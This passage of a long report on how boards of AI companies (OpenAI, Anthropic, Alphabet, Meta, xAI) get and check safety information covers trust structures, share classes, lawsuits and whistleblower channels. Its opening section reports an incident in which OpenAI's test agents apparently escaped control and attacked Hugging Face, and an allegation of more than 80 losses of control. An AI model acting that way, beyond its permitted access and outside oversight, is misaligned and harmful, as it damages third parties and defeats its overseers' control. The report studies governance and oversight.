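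The committee had some evidence that did not come from management. OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated why the agents acted as they did and published their own report. A board more urgently needs to know which managers knew what in May and June, and OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing that internally.

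### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026 and told reporters his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the foundation and the company as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, "without proper oversight", to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it "ignored or missed signs" of trouble in the weeks before the attack. The complaint calls both defendants "OpenAI", so these allegations, which the state still has to prove, don't separate the directors' alleged failures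 from the staff's.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many the committee had heard about. Its members could find out in an afternoon by asking for what the company gave the attorney general and comparing it with their own briefing papers. If the numbers differ, they should ask who decided which incidents to leave out of their briefings.

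They could also check how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it discovered the attack only after Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and its staff made the connection the next day, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in but before OpenAI notified Hugging Face. Timestamped logs and emails should settle this fairly easily.

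California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and "thwarted" the investigation. In August, OpenAI had conceded that the incident "should never have occurred" and that poor escalation of early warnings contributed to it, but said customers' data was unaffected. The complaint also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which it attributes to current and former employees. The same words appear in the statement Christiano published when he joined the committee.

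### Nine directors with two jobs

Critics' main objection is that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company the foundation is supposed to control, so they would be overseeing themselves. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argued that switching between their duties to the foundation and to the company would be hard even for conscientious directors acting in good faith. If they end up loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors means very little. Law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

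According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors who were serving before Christiano arrived also have business ties to OpenAI. They include Taylor and D'Angelo, whose companies use OpenAI's models, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026 and run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties are not improper in themselves, and under the memorandum, the company's board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

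Shareholders can also put pressure on the company's directors, because they can remove them by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation held 26% and the others 74%, so if votes follow shares, removing a director without the foundation's support would take about nine-tenths of the others' votes. That would be hard to get, but shareholders might come close if a director stopped a very profitable model. They cannot remove Kolter or Christiano this way, because neither is on the company's board.

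Even those two are not entirely free of the problem. The foundation will receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed.

*OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked how it would preserve the foundation's independence. The attorneys general addressed this mostly through the conditions they negotiated. Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". The Safety and Security Committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and the foundation had a year to find a second director who would also stay off it. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each, partly from the company's own chief compliance officer.

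OpenAI appointed Christiano as the second director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, called this the bare minimum. The number of directors was the minimum required, but the choice of Christiano was better than the condition required, since the foundation could have complied by appointing someone who knew nothing about AI safety.

One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards see the company's finances, plans and personnel disputes in the ordinary course of their work. An entirely separate foundation board would have to ask for this information. Directors on both boards can also inspect the company's records under section 220(d), because they are directors of the company. Kolter and Christiano, the two directors with the fewest conflicts, probably have that right only over the foundation's records and have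 to rely on a contract to see the company's.

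## Anthropic: directors chosen by a trust

At Anthropic, too, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the directors. It has five seats for trustees who, according to Anthropic (2026), are independent of management and investors and hold no shares in the company. None of the four trustees serving in October 2026 was also a director. Anthropic therefore doesn't have OpenAI's problem of directors overseeing themselves, but its trustees see less of the company and have to judge the directors, who in turn have to judge the executives.

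Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Stokel-Walker reports. The share offering preserved the trust's right to elect a majority of the board and gave the company's seven founders a majority of the votes on nearly all other matters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had not had extra votes before.

### Who votes for whom

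Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | The founders' company, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for three directors |
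| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Election and removal of four directors |

The founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes their Class F share. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, and if they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

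Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The seven control a majority of the general vote, though by Lichtenberg's figures they together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

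When Anthropic filed for the offering, its seven-seat board had six members. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, held the three seats that the founders' votes now decide. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty.

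When the trust appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The following month Jay Kreps, another of those directors, resigned. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest, and nothing about the resignation points to a dispute. His departure ended the trust's majority after a matter of weeks, and five months later the trust still had not filled the seat.

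That left three directors from each side. Under the charter in force in early October, according to loops, the chief executive broke ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei's side could therefore win a vote on ordinary business that split by side. The trust was entitled to elect the majority and could have ended this advantage by appointing another director.

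### Control of the nominating committee

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which is a listed company where one holder or group has most of the votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, attributes this to the trust's power over the board. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on its committee, where she helps choose directors.

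The nominating committee also has some power over the trust's choices. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the committee can reject the trust's candidate for that seat and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

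The trust can therefore fill three seats as it likes, the founders decide three, and the seventh may depend on a staff vote. If the trust wanted a majority of directors willing to confront the founders, it might have to win an election among the founders' employees. At OpenAI, employees helped reverse Altman's firing by threatening to quit. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, but only on one director. They would presumably know as little about the evidence as OpenAI's staff did, because trustees could hardly share confidential complaints about an executive during an election campaign.

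Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, also chairs the board, so directors who wanted to discuss him would have to raise it with her or bypass her. Hastings, as lead independent director, is the obvious person for them to call.

### What trustees and directors may know

The trust's clearest right to information is advance notice of certain major actions. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic wrote that "protective provisions" in the Class T stock require the company to notify the trust of actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. loops gives two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees could then ask the directors they elected to stop the deal.

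This is useful for large transactions, which are documented in contracts, but much less useful for judging an executive's honesty. If a founder told a colleague that a model didn't need a safety review when it did, as Altman allegedly told Murati, neither example would require anyone to tell the trustees.

The trust also advises the board and Anthropic's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI, according to Anthropic. Trustees need some safety briefings to give sensible advice, but a briefing from executives is only the first of the five steps of checking.

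The trustees could check more if they had a right to call in outsiders. According to *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, the trust can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers from its models. A blog post is a weak source for a legal right, but such a right would let the trustees get corroboration on a technical question without having to answer it themselves.

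Breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards that more capable models need, are closer to questions about conduct. Under the October 2024 version, staff could anonymously report a suspected breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was to update the directors regularly on substantial cases. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. The policy also called for a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

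As directors, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan can inspect Anthropic's records under section 220(d), a right the trustees don't have. The trust owns one share, which presumably gives it a shareholder's much narrower inspection rights, so trustees who suspect a problem would do better to ask a director to inspect the records.

Outsiders can now read the rules that bind the trust. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed its terms. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. This disclosure, which loops had asked for earlier that month, is an improvement, but the public still can't learn from the trust agreement what executives report to the trustees, or how often.

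### A complaint about a founder, step by step

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic finds messages suggesting that one of the founders misreported the result of a safety test. The engineer could use an internal reporting channel, write to Hastings, approach Narasimhan or Liddell, the two directors on the board's safety and risk committee, or contact a trustee. Whoever sorts the internal complaints could block a report made that way, and fear of being identified could keep the engineer from using any of these routes.

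A trustee who received the messages could do little with them directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A trustee could advise the board, question the executives and talk to the directors the trust elected, but probably could not order an employee to produce the test results. The engineer would do better to contact a director first, though an engineer who had read about the trust in the news might not know that.

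The director could check that the messages were real by demanding the originals from the company's systems, though, as at OpenAI, whoever fetched them might warn the founder. To check a claim about a test, the director could also ask the people who ran it or METR, an outside evaluator whose staff have employee-like access at Anthropic. Neither the testers nor METR would be much help in checking what two executives said to each other in private.

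A proper inquiry would need more directors. The safety and risk committee might be able to start one if the complaint concerned a model, but a complaint about an executive's finances or treatment of staff would fit its remit less well. The full board could create a special committee by majority vote. The trust's four directors could do this alone with all seven seats filled, but with the fourth trust seat empty, the other three would need the vote of Razavi or one of the Amodeis. If the complaint were about Dario Amodei, his conflict of interest should keep him from breaking a tie, but a tied motion would still fail.

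Counting seats this way shows who could block an inquiry, but it can mislead about who would. Razavi represents neither the founders nor the trust, although the founders' votes now decide whether she keeps her seat. Directors the trust elected may like and believe the founders. At OpenAI, Sutskever cast the deciding vote against Altman even though he was an executive and co-founder himself.

After an inquiry, a majority of the board could dismiss the founder as an executive, and the founders could not directly reverse that decision with their 50.1% of the general vote. But a Delaware board generally can't remove one of its own members, so the founders, if they stayed united, could keep a dismissed chief executive on the board. He would still have a director's right to inspect records and would know what the other directors were planning. If a majority of the founders could not agree, the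 public shareholders would in effect decide whether he stayed.

If the directors it chose refused to act, the trust could replace them without proving anything about the executive. Trustees would only need to conclude that the board had not properly investigated a serious complaint, which they could judge by asking the directors whom they had interviewed and which records they had obtained. If the replacements included the designated director, the nominating committee could send the matter to the employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee and would have a conflict of interest if the complaint were about her or her brother.

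It is less certain how a decision about a model would be made. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit power to halt releases. Anthropic's directors could use the board's general authority over the company to stop one, but they would have to know about the problem in time and get a majority to agree.

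### How the trust could lose

Accounts differ on how others can overrule the trust, partly because they describe different documents from different years. In 2023, Anthropic listed three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could agree on changes with the board or with the other stockholders. Under "failsafe" provisions, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

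That supermajority grew as the trust gained power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page that an AI model checked against an older charter, gives the threshold as 85% of voting power from November 2025. An earlier entry gives 75% for the period before that, as one of two routes. The other required majorities of the founders' and preferred stock.

loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent. loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. That agreement is now Exhibit 99.1, and it, rather than any of the earlier summaries, determines how stockholders can end the trust.

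The founders' new votes would matter a lot under a threshold like the old one. Suppose an override needed 85% of the general vote and these new votes counted toward it. The founders could block any override on their own, since the remaining votes total only 49.9%. To pass one, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the remaining votes, and their own Class A shares would supply some of those. Large investment funds might well vote with the founders if the trust had just blocked a profitable product. An override would still be hard, but the founders would no longer need the support of nearly every large investor.

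Under the prospectus, Reuters reports, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit if the trust's stock disappeared or ended up with someone who doesn't share the trust's purpose. Those provisions require directors to balance investors' returns against the public interest, which leaves them plenty of room to favor investors.

The nominating committee's power over the designated director is easier to use than any of these routes. The committee only has to object to one candidate and persuade the employees, without abolishing the trust or winning over public shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026) is probably referring to this power in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* when he writes that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

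### Two views of the design

Before the offering, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, made the best-known case against the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Most of the secrecy he complained about has since ended. His main point still partly holds, because the founders are now the most powerful stockholders and have a say over the trust's deciding seat.

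Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, read the prospectus. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them leave. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

The trust's first five trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who is now on the OpenAI foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND research institute. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, remained from the original five. The other trustees that month were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's arrival that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

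These are capable people, and Stubbs at least is used to judging technical evidence for the government. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they will need experts they trust to tell them when a risk report is wrong. The same is true of the safety and risk committee, although Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines and should recognize a bad safety case.

The trust's defenders argue that an ordinary company's directors have strong reasons to put stockholders first, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider other people's interests, but those people still can't remove a director who ignores them. To address this, Anthropic created the trust in 2023 as "a different kind of stockholder", with the power to elect directors but no money at stake.

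In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman present this as a way to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". They were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design the trust, and Berger and Simmerman's firm also worked on the share offering. So they know the structure well and have good reason to defend it.

Anthropic also defended the provisions that critics dislike most. It called the trust an experiment, said that people rarely get such a design right the first time, and wanted a way to fix it without the trustees' permission if necessary. That is reasonable, because trustees who answer to nobody could be foolish or captured, and they choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. Frazier called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". But the founders could use the same provision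 just as easily against good trustees who have annoyed them.

Even a stronger trust might not use its power well. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that directors appointed to guard a company's mission can damage it, with OpenAI's 2023 board as the main example. The paper makes a better case against directors acting without good evidence than against giving them the power to act.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's trustees have ever challenged management. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with a commentary by the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". A trust that privately persuaded executives to change course would leave the same public record as one that never asked a difficult question, so a lack of public disputes shouldn't count for or against it. The public knows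 how many delays OpenAI's safety committee formally requested only because Kolter testified in court. Anthropic's trustees could publish similar figures every year without naming anyone, including how many outside reviews they requested and how many complaints about executives reached them.

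## Alphabet, Meta and xAI: AI labs inside founder-controlled companies

OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build AI, and their directors oversee little else. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI labs and xAI belong to larger companies, whose directors also oversee search advertising, social networks or rockets. The head of the lab reports to the parent company's chief executive, who reports to the board. A safety finding therefore has to go through at least one more manager to reach the directors, who must divide their time between AI and the company's other businesses.

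Founders also hold most of the votes at all three parent companies. In 2025, Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had a little over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg had about three-fifths at Meta. Elon Musk was to control more than 82% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, after its June 2026 stock-market listing, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

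Independent directors at a founder-controlled company keep their seats only as long as the founder wants them there. But a founder can monitor executives better than they can. Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board without running the company, and they know its technology well, so its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have trouble misleading them about an AI model. Meta and SpaceX lack this check because the founder is the chief executive.

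### Who oversees xAI

xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's directors are therefore responsible for xAI's chatbot, Grok, as well as for rockets, satellite internet and X.

RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that SpaceX's board has nine members and that Musk chairs it. He is also chief executive and chief technical officer. His Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect a majority of the directors, and he has enough of the overall vote to elect the rest. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) objected that SpaceX planned to use its controlled-company status to avoid having a majority of independent directors and fully independent nominating and pay committees. Nasdaq still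 requires an independent audit committee, so an xAI employee with a complaint about Musk would probably do best to start there.

SpaceX's directors also lack the power to fire their chief executive, which OpenAI's directors used in 2023 despite having thin evidence. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which investors point out that, "as a mathematical matter", he would have to vote against himself. Even with conclusive evidence against him, the directors could not fire him, though they could question him, resign or go to a regulator.

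SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules on inspection and oversight don't apply to it. Texas, like Delaware, lets directors examine company records for purposes related to their role. But since 2025 Texas has also let listed companies set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. Few investors in a company this large could meet a 3% minimum.

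The board's responsibilities may soon grow again. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) reports that both companies' boards have formed special committees to explore a merger. A special committee is supposed to decide a matter without the people who have a personal stake in it, but Musk decides whether the members of SpaceX's committee keep their seats.

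### Alphabet's $500 million promise

Much of what is public about how Alphabet's board gets its information comes from a lawsuit by two pension funds. They alleged that Alphabet's directors and senior executives had failed for more than a decade to deal with Google's growing antitrust exposure. The funds settled in 2025. Their law firm, Scott+Scott, describes the terms in *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), which presents them favorably because it asks the court to approve the settlement.

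According to the funds' lawyers, many of the worst decisions made sense to the product teams and never reached legal or compliance staff. If so, Google's executives could not have warned the directors about them. Google replied that it had spent years building strong compliance processes and was "happy to make these commitments" to avoid a long lawsuit, as Radical Compliance's *Google Promises Compliance Overhaul* (2025) reports.

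Alphabet's main promise was to spend $500 million on compliance within ten years. In the *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that this was total rather than additional spending, and asked how much Alphabet already spent. At a hearing in July, she summed up the company's answer as "It's really hard to calculate, Judge" and said it had set off alarm bells. She compared the promise to guaranteeing her teenage son an allowance of at least $15 when he had been getting $20 for years.

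Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, then told the court that the company had spent $11 million on its central compliance project in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). At the 2024 rate, it would spend the promised $500 million in about six and a half years. Feldman said that the figures left out a lot of other compliance work and that he expected Alphabet to spend the money faster than promised. He cited a similar pledge of $310 million over ten years, which the company had nearly met in five. This suggests that Alphabet keeps its promises, but also that it promises sums it would have spent anyway.

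Lin had the same problem an outside director has. She asked for a basic number, got a vague answer, and got a usable one only after making clear that she would not approve the settlement without it. Alphabet's board had approved it in April. The directors may or may not have asked what the company was already spending.

The new board committee probably matters more than the money. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee used to handle legal and regulatory risk alongside the accounts. A separate risk and compliance committee now handles that risk, and the company's most senior compliance officials report to it directly. Feldman called the committee "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and said the two sides had fought harder over it than over the money. Lin also saw real value in it, but pointed out that the funds' central allegation was that insiders had captured the board, which a new committee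 of the same board does not directly address.

Lin entered final judgment in October 2025 and kept the power to enforce the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). This is a rare case in which someone outside the company can check whether a board reform happened.

### From a DeepMind test to an Alphabet director

The settlement also supplies part of the route by which a safety finding at Google DeepMind could reach the board. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out levels of dangerous capability, such as serious help with a cyberattack, and what staff should do as a model approaches one. Under the February 2025 version, staff write a response plan and submit it to one or more of three internal bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

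All three consist of Google's own people. The Trust and Compliance Council is the most senior, and Feldman told the court that everyone on it reports directly to Pichai. A second committee of vice presidents meets about every other month to carry out its strategy. A finding could therefore travel in these steps:

1. DeepMind's testers find that a model is close to a dangerous level.
2. One of DeepMind's two councils reviews the response plan.
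3. The Trust and Compliance Council hears about it, if the matter seems important enough.
4. A senior compliance official, or Pichai himself, tells the board's risk and compliance committee.

Anyone along the way can honestly conclude that the problem is under control and needs to go no further. The last step, reaching the committee, is the least certain, because the settlement made the committee responsible for legal, regulatory and competition risks. If European or Californian law requires Google to report a finding, the finding clearly falls within the committee's remit. A worrying result that breaks no rule might go to the full board, to another committee or to nobody. Feldman told Lin that within two years most of the $500 million could go to "AI regulation in Europe", so the committee will probably hear a good deal about AI law, but it could still hear little about what the models can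 do.

### Chats that disappear after a day

Google deletes its internal chats after 24 hours by default. For years the company let individual employees decide which ones to keep, even when a lawsuit required it to preserve evidence. One federal court sanctioned Google for this, and according to Scott+Scott, at least three courts have criticized its record-keeping.

Suppose an engineer tells a manager by chat on Monday that someone ran a safety test wrongly, and the manager replies that the report should leave this out. By Wednesday both messages are gone. Three months later the engineer tells an independent director. The director has a legal right to inspect the company's records, but there is no record of the exchange, so if the manager denies it, the director has only two conflicting accounts.

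A screenshot of a deleted message would help, but the director could not compare it with the original or read the messages around it. By contrast, the OpenAI directors who received Sutskever's file in 2023 could in principle have checked his screenshots against OpenAI's own systems. Automatic deletion can prevent a director from authenticating a document, which is the second of the five steps in checking a claim. It also destroys messages that would have cleared an innocent manager.

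A company could easily keep the channels in which staff discuss safety tests, even if it deletes small talk. There are decent reasons for deleting small talk, since stored messages can leak and people may raise a half-formed worry more readily in a chat that will be deleted.

Alphabet promised less than that. The funds' lawyers write at one point that the settlement guarantees a record of whistleblower reports and compliance concerns. But when they describe it more specifically, they say Google will keep an employee's chats beyond 24 hours once it has issued that employee a litigation hold. Companies issue these instructions to preserve evidence when they expect to be sued, and a director usually needs the messages much earlier. If the more specific description is right, the engineer's chat would still be deleted.

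### The suit against Meta's directors

A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Meta, then called Facebook, to protect its users' privacy. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of some 50 million users through a personality quiz. Shareholders sued, alleging that Zuckerberg, his chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and nine other directors had ignored warning signs that the company was violating the order, as The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023) reports.

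The directors would have known about the order, because it required Facebook to tell every director what it contained, and the board's audit committee monitored compliance. There were also public warnings. The Guardian reported in 2015 that the quiz's creator had sold user data to Cambridge Analytica, and French and European regulators fined the company in 2017 over its handling of data. Sandy Parakilas, a former operations manager, told British lawmakers that he had warned senior executives about weak data protection and that they had ignored him. By his account, he did not warn the board.

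The directors also had reason to be confident. *In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation* (Slights, 2019) records that an independent firm assessed Facebook's privacy controls three times and attested each time that they met or exceeded the order's requirements. After the Guardian's story, Facebook blocked the quiz and got written confirmation from Cambridge Analytica and others that they had destroyed the data. Facebook considered the matter closed, but the confirmation was reportedly false. The company had not checked the accused parties' answer against any evidence they did not control.

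Slights, a Delaware judge, found "some evidence" that Facebook's board had failed in its oversight, which was enough to let shareholders inspect company records but well short of a finding of wrongdoing. In 2023 another judge, Travis Laster, allowed the main claims to proceed. According to News4JAX's *Delaware judge refuses to dismiss Facebook shareholder suit over user data privacy* (2023), he said the complaint told "a story of directors who were on notice of the law breaking". At that stage he had to assume that everything in the complaint was true. The defendants denied all the allegations and said the evidence would show that Facebook had robust protections and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived it.

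Some of that evidence no longer existed, so neither later directors nor a court could check it. Sandberg regularly deleted emails more than 30 days old from a personal Gmail account, and an outside director, Jeffrey Zients, had a personal account that kept messages for only about six months. The company had told both to preserve relevant material. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Memorandum Opinion Imposing Sanctions for Spoliation* (2025) sanctioned Sandberg but not Zients. Laster thought it likely that "the most sensitive and probative exchanges are gone", as Bloomberg Law's *Facebook's Sandberg Sanctioned in Delaware for Lost Emails* (2025) reports. The defense argued that Sandberg avoided using the account for company business but could not control where other people wrote to her.

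The trial opened on July 16, 2025. Zients testified that day, and the two sides settled the next morning, before Zuckerberg or Sandberg had to appear. The defendants admitted nothing. Hals reports for Reuters that shareholders had sought $8 billion and that Meta received $190 million from the directors' and officers' liability insurance. The court approved the deal in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

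Meta also agreed to some changes described in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025). A board committee will get quarterly summaries of all identified privacy issues, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Meta had to remove Zuckerberg's authority to decide on directors' potential conflicts of interest.

This was the first case on the duty of oversight to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025), and it ended without a ruling on any director's conduct. The court did not decide what the directors knew about the violations, or when. It also did not decide how far a board may rely on clean reports from an outside assessor when newspapers and foreign regulators report problems, which would have been very useful for AI labs to know. Two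 of the defendants now help oversee AI labs, Reed Hastings at Anthropic and Sue Desmond-Hellmann at OpenAI.

### What these boards hear about AI

Very little is publicly known about what the directors of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX learn about AI safety. Outsiders can't tell how often the directors see test results, whether they have ever delayed a model, or whether they talk to safety staff without executives present. The directors may do all of this regularly, but listed companies rarely publish what their boards discuss.

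A regulator can give independent directors a direct source of information, as the FTC did at Meta. Under their 2019 settlement, Meta had to set up an independent privacy committee of the board, and an outside assessor reports to that committee every quarter. But Meta's framework for dangerous AI capabilities, first published in February 2025, left the decisions to senior people inside the company.

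Shareholders could try to find out more by demanding records, as they did over privacy and antitrust, but the process is slow. A Facebook shareholder first demanded records in April 2018, and the company was still handing over documents in May 2021. Delaware has since narrowed what shareholders can get.

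## Staff reports that bypass the chief executive

Employees can get information to directors much faster than shareholders can, and they usually know more. They also have more to lose. Until 2024, OpenAI could penalize some of them financially for speaking out, even after they had left.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them from criticizing the company "for the rest of their lives" and from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

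Former employees can be very useful to directors, because the chief executive no longer controls their pay or promotion. These terms still gave OpenAI leverage over them, and a cautious lawyer might well have advised them not to criticize Altman, even to a director.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in any document. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. If that is true, directors who relied on him for news were unlikely to have known either. Within about a week, OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and promised not to cancel vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

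In June, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, according to TIME. The signatories asked AI companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. Verifiable anonymity is a demanding standard because employees must be able to confirm, without taking the company's word for it, that nobody can identify them.

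OpenAI (2026) says it introduced an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. But the company's own compliance staff run it and decide which reports go further. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalize staff for going to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI denied ever barring such reports and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

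### California's route to the board

Since January 2026, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required large AI developers to send some staff reports to their directors. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before.

The law protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring people. That clearly includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities. It may include a security engineer, and it excludes contractors. Early drafts protected contractors and board members too, but amendments in September 2025 removed them, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

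A covered employee can use the internal channel to report two things in good faith:

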